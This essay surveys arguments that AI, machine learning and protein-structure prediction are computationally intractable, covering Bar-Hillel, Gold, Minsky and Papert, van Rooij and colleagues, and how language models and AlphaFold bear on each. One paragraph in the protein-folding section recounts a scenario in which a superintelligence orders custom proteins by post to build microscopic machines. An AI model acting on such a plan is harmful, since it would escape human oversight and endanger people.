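Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, came across the same difficulty before it had a name. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a computer could translate a very short story about a boy who has lost his toy box and then finds it. The difficult sentence is "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

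Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for readers who already know about the world. A machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

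A single rule of arithmetic produces all those facts about chairs, so the example does not establish that the encyclopedia must be infinite. Bar-Hillel saw this and granted that a machine might make the same inferences. He still objected that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make them when a person would, which is the relevance problem.

He also warned against measuring progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain. But Bar-Hillel thought settling those four would take many times the effort already spent, and that no conceivable effort would settle the last few per cent. He admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare,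 but argued that as long as they sometimes occur, a translation service that promises human quality needs a person to check the output. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that he and a growing minority were now quite certain that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on technical texts.

### What machines can now do

For decades Bar-Hillel's forecast looked right. The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing knowledge was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff wrote millions of common-sense facts and rules in logic. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that critics have judged Cyc's results harshly, given the resources it used.

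Translation improved greatly once programs learned from text instead. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge collections of writing, translate the sentence about the pen correctly. That alone is weak evidence, because the example has been in print since 1960 and is probably in their training data, but they also handle newly invented sentences of the same kind. For technical texts in major languages, the claim of 1962 is no longer true. Human checkers remain common where errors have serious consequences, and the 2024 findings of the field's main annual contest were subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

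Bar-Hillel was largely right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but he was wrong to believe that nobody could supply it. A machine can't learn how big a pen is from the words around "pen" in one story, but it can get a good idea from the words around "pen" in millions of other texts. Weaver's suggestion therefore worked, on a scale that neither man considered.

The same thing happened with a test designed to require common sense. In 1972 Terry Winograd compared the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" in place of "feared". Changing that one word changes whom "they" refers to. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, called Winograd schemas, which he hoped would defeat programs that relied on word statistics. At a contest in 2016 the best entry got 58% right.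 By 2019 language models with extra training on similar problems scored above 90%. Other researchers then created roughly 44,000 new problems and filtered out those that simple word associations give away. People get 94% of these right, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023.

A Winograd schema presents all the necessary text in one sentence, whereas an agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, has to find the relevant information itself. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives agents 500 real reports of software faults, each with the program's entire code, though the fault may involve only a few lines. The agent searches for names mentioned in the report, opens some of the files, tries a change and runs the program's tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model fixed 80.9% of the faults in November 2025. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, partly because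 models had seen some of the answers in training.

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was about 50 minutes for the best model in March 2025, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. To finish tasks that long, an agent must repeatedly decide what to look at and what to ignore.

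Agents have also failed in ways that recall Dennett's R1. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. When a customer pointed out that the shop charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a nearby fridge, the model did not change its plan. When someone offered it $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it did not take up the offer. It had the information it needed in both cases. In a second trial, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though one was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, which a 1958 American law forbids.

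### Solved or avoided?

Language models select relevant information partly through a mechanism called attention. As the model processes a word, it calculates a score s for each word so far, using comparisons it learned in training, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all words j)

Suppose that, for "pen", "box" scores 4, "toy" scores 3 and "John" scores 0. If we ignore the other words, these scores give weights of 72%, 27% and 1%, so "box" has the most influence on how the model represents "pen".

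In its basic form, this mechanism checks everything in the text, much as R1D1 tried to do. A text of 100,000 words has about five billion pairs of words, and a modern chip can compare them all in milliseconds. The model repeats the process many times with different learned comparisons, and later rounds work on the results of earlier ones. Three facts can therefore jointly affect the outcome without the model listing every set of three. Facts learned in training are spread across the model's parameters, and it does not go through those facts one by one either. The premise that finding what is relevant requires checking every combination therefore fails, although the model is not guaranteed to give the right facts a high weight.

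Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to a solution. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that the wider dispute over whether these systems have human-like capacities or only match patterns stems from deeper disagreements about language and cognition. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs write that the models seem to know, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", which facts are relevant in many situations, and they expect this to improve. But they deny that the models understand anything, and attribute the models' success to patterns in human language use that reflect what matters to people.

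In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, David Danks and two colleagues went further, arguing that current models already have human-level general intelligence, which they defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected that a large enough look-up table could in principle pass any such test. That is a reasonable objection to a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't support the argument that machines would need too many resources, because language models, unlike such a table, fit in a data centre.

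On the opposing view, the models avoid the problem because people have already solved it for them. Martin and Williams describe ChatGPT as one part of a partnership in which people write and select the training texts and then compose the prompts. This describes a chatbot answering a well-posed question better than it describes an agent searching unfamiliar code. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes the related criticism that models face a "prediction frame problem" because they are limited to their training data and can't keep learning as language changes. Agents now get around part of this by reading new documents and keeping notes, but that doesn't change what the underlying model has learned. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) still defines the frame problem as AI's inability to separate important factors from unimportant ones without help, which is hard to reconcile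 with agents' performance on long tasks.

Direct tests of the frame problem do little to establish whether machines can solve it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes an experiment that gave 13 models the problem as a written question, and several commercial models scored consistently well. But a question a few sentences long leaves out most of the details a robot would have to ignore, and the models' training data probably included discussions of the frame problem.

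Tests that add something irrelevant, or leave something obvious unsaid, are more informative. In 2025 researchers found that adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to mathematics problems more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would get them wrong. In February 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two recommended walking, apparently because the distance was short, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Only five recommended driving in all ten repeated trials. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, about seven in ten chose to drive.

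## Proofs that machines could not learn from data

Language models learned their common sense from text, which some specialists once thought impossible. In 1965 Margaret Masterman, who led a pioneering language-computing group at Cambridge, wrote that the possible patterns of word use in a whole language "cannot possibly be found in any finite time", even with a row of the largest computers imaginable. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote her remark above their own proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

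Between 1965 and 2024, other researchers published mathematical results that seemed to support Masterman. The mathematics was sound, but each prediction that machines would fail also depended on an assumption about what the task required.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning a language from examples. He treated a language as a set of permitted strings of words, and assumed the learner knows which languages are possible. A teacher presents the strings of one language in any order, with any repetitions, but must eventually include every string. After each string the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it doesn't know that they are (Wikipedia, *Language identification in the limit*). Gold proved that if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner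 can succeed on all of them from permitted strings alone.

For example, suppose language 1 contains only the string "ha", language 2 also contains "ha ha", and so on, while the unlimited language contains strings of any number of "ha"s. The teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, which it must eventually do because language 1 might be the answer. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses language 2. If this goes on for ever, the teacher presents every string of the unlimited language, and the learner never settles on it.

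People mostly used Gold's theorem to argue about children. Adults seldom tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that something else must therefore stop a child from guessing too large a language, and that it must be an inborn ability specific to language. Many thought Gold had given this argument a precise mathematical form. The argument becomes a prediction about machines if someone adds that a machine without this ability cannot learn a human language.

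Noam Chomsky and two co-authors came close to saying that machines could not learn from data in *The New York Times* in March 2023. They contrasted ChatGPT with a child who learns grammar from "minuscule data", and suggested that such programs might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to other people. Current models explain the sentence correctly.

Gold suggested three ways around his result. Perhaps there are fewer possible human languages than it seems, perhaps children receive corrections that nobody has noticed, or perhaps the examples do not arrive in just any order. The last suggestion matters most for machines, because ordinary text does not come from a teacher who is trying to mislead. Suppose a language permitted four "ha"s in a row and one sentence in 10,000 took this form. The chance of seeing no such sentence in 100,000 would be about e^(−10),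 or 1 in 22,000, so their absence would be strong evidence that the language forbids them. By 1969 researchers had shown that a learner that assumes sentences are drawn at random can learn a large class of grammars from permitted sentences alone.

A machine that writes also doesn't need to identify its language. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's teacher but asked the learner only to produce new permitted strings. They proved this is possible for any list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long one. If every language in the example also permits any number of "ho"s, the learner still cannot discover the limit on "ha", but it can always produce something new and correct by writing a longer run of "ho". A learner this cautious may use only a small part of its language, so the proof doesn't explain the variety in chatbots' writing.

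Gold's definition was popular until Valiant's theory of the 1980s, which requires only a probably accurate answer. Shafer (2021) writes in the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* that the limitations of Gold's definition help to explain Valiant's choices.

Gold's theorem still holds, and children still need far less language than machines. A leading model trains on trillions of words, more than ten thousand times what a child hears. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) suggests that training resembles very fast evolution in an environment of pure text more than it resembles a child's learning. On that view, some of the data make up for what a child inherits. But the gap is partly due to developers choosing to train on so much text. The annual BabyLM contest limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by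 the age of 13, and the better entries get more than 80% of a standard set of grammatical contrasts right.

### Perceptrons

Two years after Gold's paper, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. Each of its many detectors takes some points of an image as input and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each of these outputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

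A perceptron whose detectors each look at a single point cannot tell whether exactly one of two points is black. It answers yes when the weights of the black points, w₁ and w₂, add up to more than a threshold θ. It must answer yes when only one point is black, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It must answer no when neither is black, so θ ≥ 0, and no when both are, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But the first two inequalities give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

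Minsky and Papert proved much more general limits. They showed that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points in an image is odd, only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point. Suppose each detector looks at no more than k of the image's n points. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity, so the perceptron would still work if we replaced its total with the average over all rearrangements. That average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. To get parity right, it must cross the threshold n times as this number goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k crosses a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n. They also proved that no fixed k is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece on images of every size.

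These theorems apply to machines with one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) separates the proved claim, that a single layer cannot represent certain functions, from the broader claim that networks of any depth would need too many resources to represent complex functions. Only the broader claim is an intractability argument, and nobody had proved it.

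A second layer is enough to compute parity. The network has n intermediate units, and unit j switches on if at least j points are black. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. Three black points switch on units 1, 2 and 3, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which indicates an odd number. With four black points the output is 0, which indicates an even number.

In 1969 there was no well-known way to train intermediate units. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised one, called backpropagation. It calculates how a small change in each weight, in any layer, would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert still doubted that this would work beyond small examples. Deep networks with billions of weights now learn by the same method.

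Parity turned out to be hard to learn, even for networks that can represent it. In a typical example, each string of 100 bits is labeled by whether it has an odd number of ones in a secret set of positions. A guess at the set that is wrong by a single position predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so the network gets almost no indication of which way to move its weights. *The subset parity learning problem* compares a closely related situation to a game in which a box answers "warmer" or "colder" at each press, but the answer is genuine less than once in 10^30 presses.

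A program that treats each label as an equation can find the secret set from a little over 100 examples. If some labels are randomly wrong, nobody knows any fast method. So there are simple rules that networks cannot learn by backpropagation in a reasonable time. Images and text are easier to learn from, because a network that has learned part of the pattern usually makes fewer errors than one that has learned none.

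### Training a network of three nodes

Backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that a method with such a guarantee would have to solve an NP-complete problem, even for a tiny network. Their network has any number of inputs but only three nodes: two intermediate threshold units and one output. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives the right answer on every example in a list.

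With one unit, the question is whether a single flat boundary separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples, which standard methods can answer quickly. With two units, each "no" example may lie beyond either boundary, so the number of ways to divide the "no" examples between the boundaries grows exponentially with the number of such examples.

Blum and Rivest concluded only that people looking for a perfect training method would not escape the difficulty by keeping their networks simple, and should look for a network and an input encoding that suit the problem. Their paper includes a case where training is hard but becomes easier with a more powerful network.

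Other researchers were more pessimistic, though not necessarily because of this theorem. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled in *Nature* in 2015 that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. Many had expected training by small steps to get stuck at poor solutions, they wrote.

A network is easier to train when it is larger than the task needs. With 1,000 different examples, one can choose a random direction along which they all fall at different places, then put a threshold unit in each gap where the label changes. The output can then switch between yes and no at each of these gaps, as in the parity network. The resulting network always fits the examples perfectly. It needs at most 999 units, and building it takes little more work than sorting the examples. Engineers also accept a few errors, whereas the theorem concerns a perfect fit. Finding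 even a good approximate fit can be NP-hard in the worst case, so accepting errors helps only because nobody designs real examples to be difficult.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a standard collection of small photographs, and a neural network trained in the ordinary way still got every label right. This showed that fitting the examples was no longer the obstacle. But random labels contain no pattern, so the network had memorised them and learned nothing that would help it label a new photograph.

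### Bias, variance and the number of examples

In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat gave a mathematical argument that flexible learners need too many examples to do well on new cases. They concluded that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, regardless of hardware.

Their argument starts from a standard formula. Imagine training the same learner many times on different random samples, and each time asking it to predict the value at a point x, where the best possible prediction is f(x). Then

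average squared error = (average prediction − f(x))² + variance of the predictions

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains whatever the sample. The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A rigid learner has high bias if its assumptions are wrong, and a flexible one has high variance because it fits the random details of its sample.

Suppose a learner estimates the price of a house by averaging the prices of the most similar houses in its data, and individual prices vary around the norm with a variance of 4. If it uses only the most similar house, its estimate has a variance of 4 and almost no bias. If it averages 16 houses, the variance falls to 0.25, but some of the houses are less similar. If these shift the average by 1.5, the squared bias is 2.25, and the sum of variance and squared bias is 2.5. The learner can make both small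 only if it has enough examples to find 16 closer matches. When two numbers describe each house, halving the distance to the matches takes about 4 times as many examples. With 20 numbers, it takes about a million (2^20) times as many. With the 256 pixels of a small image, the factor is about 10^77.

The same kind of reasoning led to a 1994 estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require 10^30 years of records. Geman and his colleagues concluded that designers would have to build the important structure into a network beforehand, and that finding this structure was harder than learning.

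The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s support part of this. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them as showing that all learning methods do equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. To do better, a learner needs a suitable bias, meaning a preference for some patterns over others.

Convolutional networks, which LeCun and his colleagues were using to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, build in the helpful assumption that an edge or a curve looks the same wherever it appears in an image. A convolutional layer can therefore move one 5 × 5 detector across the whole image, which takes 25 weights. Connecting each pixel of a 28 × 28 image to each unit of an equally large layer takes 784², or 614,656, weights. In 2012 a convolutional network won a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the right label 15% of the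 time, against 26% for the runner-up.

So far, this matches what Geman and his colleagues recommended. But the winning network had 60 million weights and was trained on only 1.2 million photographs, so by their account its variance should have been disastrous. Later experiments showed that when a network grows well beyond the size it needs to fit its examples, its error on new cases often falls again.

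Researchers have only part of the explanation. Many settings of the weights fit the examples, and training tends to reach simple ones. For instance, if two weights both start at zero and a single example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, the values 100 and −98 would fit. But each training step changes both weights equally, so training ends at 1 and 1.

Learning systems with less built-in structure do need more data. In 2020 researchers at Google tested the vision transformer, which assumes less about images than a convolutional network does. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images and better after training on 300 million. Geman and his colleagues were right that learning without any built-in structure is hopeless, but they overestimated how much structure would be necessary. People also collected far more data than seemed likely in 1992.

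### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

Van Rooij and colleagues try to rule out success with any structure and any method. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They ask whether an engineer could find one by machine learning under ideal conditions. Their imaginary engineer can draw error-free samples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with what people do in them, and may use any learning method, including one not yet invented.

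A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when D supplies the situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the required improvement, which can be very small as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 are human-like, chance is 5%. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program needs only 5.01%. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

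The proof that this task is intractable shows that a fast method for it would give a fast method for another problem, which the authors call Perfect-vs-Chance. There, a distribution supplies strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to tell which. Someone with a fast learning method could tell as follows:

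1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on samples.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, at least one of the learning method's many runs will very probably find a program that beats chance, but if no program beats chance, every run will fail to find one. The contradiction depends on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast method, even one that uses random choices. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 did not affect that assumption.

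Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad capacity such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also argue that building the capacities separately would not help, because combining them would then be intractable.

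### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning, from the distribution of human behaviour in the description to any distribution that a program can sample efficiently in the proof. The learning method must then work on whichever of these distributions Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on the others, in which case it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from every such distribution. Computer scientists had known similar results since the 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that a method able to learn every efficiently computable rule could break widely used ciphers.

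To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. No step of the proof changes, so it would also show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, yet a network learned to do so in 2012. The proof makes no use of the unlimited range of situations to which human abilities apply, so it cannot be defended on the grounds that ImageNet is a narrow task. It would apply equally to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy for images of any size.

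A correct proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and the paper does not provide one. It defines "human-like" only by the sets B_s, which could contain anything. Real human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij stresses that the theorem covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently, so they are not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar.

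Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, the learner will certainly fail, but this is uninteresting because a person couldn't guess the key either.

He also argues that every real learner has particular biases, and that some may suit human behaviour as well as convolutional networks suit photographs. Nobody has proved or disproved that such biases exist for the whole of human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

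The proof also depends on the limit on the program's length, as Blum and Rivest's depended on the limit of three nodes. Even when no program of length k beats chance, a longer one might. A learning method free to write longer programs could then beat chance in both cases, and the test in step 4 would no longer distinguish them. Kearns and Valiant's result does not depend on such a limit, but it too concerns the hardest rules rather than typical ones.

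No one knows whether problems that are hard in the worst case must also be hard on average. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that a very general form of learning from sequences would be feasible if NP problems were easy on average. Most computer scientists doubt that they are, because modern ciphers would then be insecure, but P ≠ NP alone is not known to rule this out.

In 2026 Guerzhoy also argued from evolution that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his other objections because evolution only had to produce organisms that survived, and language happened to be among the results. Evolution did not have to match a distribution chosen in advance.

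Van Rooij has since repeated the original conclusion in the same general form, but it is hard to defend as a description of existing systems. A random string of letters is almost never a human-like answer to a question, so any chatbot that replies in relevant English beats chance by an enormous margin. Because the theorem concerns growth without limit, no finite test can refute it, but it also cannot show that today's systems fail the standard.

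The closest practical test so far is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They gave it additional training on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. These data pair situations with behaviours, much like the samples from D. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Critics then replaced the instructions in some tasks with misleading ones, and Centaur often still predicted the original human answers, although a person would have noticed the change.

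## Protein folding and the simulation of molecules

Machines also learned from data how to predict a protein's shape, an ability that many scientists had expected to come from physics. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. In water, most chains fold within seconds into one particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so they wanted a program that would work out the shape from the order.

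### Levinthal's count

A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links. If each link can take three positions, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A protein that tried 10^13 shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, *Levinthal's paradox*, 1992).

The paradox is named after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, who gave a larger figure. *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), another scientist's notes on a talk he gave, puts the number of possible shapes at 10^300 for a chain of 150 amino acids. Since proteins fold in seconds, he estimated that they could try at most about 10^8 shapes. People often cite his *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (Levinthal, 1968) for the count, but it gives none. It is only a summary, because the journal never received the full text.

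Levinthal inferred that proteins do not search at random. He thought that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form stable contacts, which guide the rest of the folding. He had some evidence that the folding route affects the final shape. One bacterial enzyme reassembled best at 37°C, but once formed it was stable up to 90°C. Mutant versions formed only at lower temperatures and were just as stable afterwards. He therefore doubted the common assumption that a protein always reaches its lowest-energy shape. He did not conclude that computers could never predict the shape, and he was using one himself to model how chains might fold.

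Zwanzig and his colleagues showed how little guidance a protein needs. In their model each link switches independently between one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong position costs extra energy U. Let K be the ratio of the time a link spends wrong to the time it spends right. Then K = 2e^(−U/kT), where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. If k₀ is the rate at which a right link goes wrong, the average time until all N links are right at once is about

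(1 + K)^N / (N k₀)

Suppose wrong links correct themselves at a rate of a billion per second, so that k₀ is K billion per second. With no energy penalty, K is 2 and a chain of 100 links takes about 8 × 10^28 years to fold. With a penalty of 2kT, K falls to 0.27 and the chain takes about one second. The time still grows exponentially with chain length, but each extra link multiplies it by about 1.27 instead of 3.

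More realistic simulations supported the same conclusion. The chemist Martin Karplus and two colleagues simulated chains of 27 beads on a grid, each with about 10^16 possible shapes. Thirty of the 200 random chains folded within about 5 × 10^7 steps. Karplus (1997) wrote in *The Levinthal paradox* that the paradox was no longer a concern, though nobody yet knew what guided real proteins so well.

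### The hardness proofs

A huge number of possible shapes does not by itself make a problem intractable. Ngo and Marks (1991) make this point in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, which has an appendix called "Fallacious intractability arguments". They compare two problems that both have exponentially many candidate routes. Finding a route that uses every road on a map exactly once is easy, but finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once is NP-complete.

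Ngo and Marks proved that finding a chain molecule's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The list 1, 3, 2 can be divided, because 1 + 2 = 3, but no known fast method works for every list. Ngo and Marks turn each number into a stiff stretch of chain of matching length, with a flexible joint between stretches. They fix the ends of the chain so far apart that each stretch must lean in one of two directions, and the chain can span the gap only if half its length leans each way. A program that quickly found the lowest-energy shape of any such chain could therefore also be used to determine quickly whether any list of whole numbers can be divided.

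Other proofs followed for chains on a grid. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, Unger and Moult (1993) chose the forces between the parts of the chain to suit the proof. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) had less freedom to choose the forces. Their paper, *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, showed that folding is NP-complete even on a flat grid with only two kinds of amino acid, one that avoids water and one that does not.

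Ngo and Marks concluded that a fast method would have to exploit some property of proteins that their artificial chains lacked. Unger and Moult went further and argued that prediction programs "must in essence mimic the pathway mechanism used by proteins themselves". Karplus instead correctly expected prediction to come mainly from comparison with known structures.

The proofs later became part of a debate about advanced AI. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of such systems, described how a superintelligence might work out how proteins fold, order custom-made proteins by post and use them to build microscopic machines. Sceptics objected that folding is NP-hard, so no intelligence could predict what the superintelligence's proteins would do. Yudkowsky and others replied that cells fold proteins without solving NP-hard problems, and that a designer can choose proteins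 whose folding is easy to predict.

Both replies have held up. Evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, whereas a random chain usually doesn't settle into one shape. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* describes natural proteins as a small, highly structured set with a few thousand families of shapes, almost nothing like the cases in the hardness proofs. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) raises the possibility that success at predicting structures hints that P = NP, but describes it as more likely that real folding is not NP-complete. The success isn't evidence that P = NP, because no program has quickly solved the artificial cases used in the hardness proofs.

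### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is a neural network that predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often has to be matched by a change in the other. Suppose position 30 is usually positively charged and position 80 negatively charged, but in some species both charges are reversed. Then they probably attract each other and are close together in the folded protein, even though they are 50 links apart on the chain. The program can also use known structures of related proteins as templates.

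The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it repeatedly. It updates each pair's entry using the entries that relate those two amino acids to each of the remaining ones. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A chain of 400 amino acids has about 64 million such combinations, which a modern chip can handle. The network learned how to use them from about 170,000 structures that biologists had found by experiment.

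The last part of the program turns the table into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves each one into place as if it were not attached to its neighbours. A real protein could not fold this way. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it, and gives each part of the structure a confidence score.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that Moult had helped found in 1994. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

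The hardness theorems remain true, but the requirement premise failed because predicting the shapes of natural proteins did not require a method that works for every chain, or any search through the possible shapes. Direct simulation also became more feasible. Fraenkel (1993) reported in *Complexity of Protein Folding* that simulating a billionth of a second of folding took about 150 hours on a mainframe. At that rate, simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would have taken 17,000 years. In 2011 the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins on a supercomputer it had built for the purpose.

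### From prediction to design

DeepMind has since predicted structures for virtually all of the 200 million proteins researchers have identified, according to Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 for AlphaFold2 and protein design* (2024). Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of that prize, and David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins. In CASP's 2024 round, assessors found that for every single-domain target (a protein, or part of one, that folds as a unit), at least one entrant had predicted the right overall fold.

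Newer programs, such as AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins.

Protein design reverses the prediction problem. The designer starts with a shape or a task and needs a chain that has that shape or performs that task. Pierce and Winfree proved in *Protein Design is NP-hard* (2002) that a standard version of the design problem is NP-hard. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, but a designer needs only one that works, not the best one.

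One common task is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2022 Baker's group tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and fewer than 1% worked. In 2023 the group used its program RFdiffusion, which starts from random positions and gradually turns them into a plausible protein. It tested fewer than 100 designs for each of five targets, and 19% worked overall. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tried to design antibodies, which are harder to design, for 52 targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each target, and for half of the targets, at least one worked. That year Baker's group also designed proteins that protected mice against lethal snake toxins.

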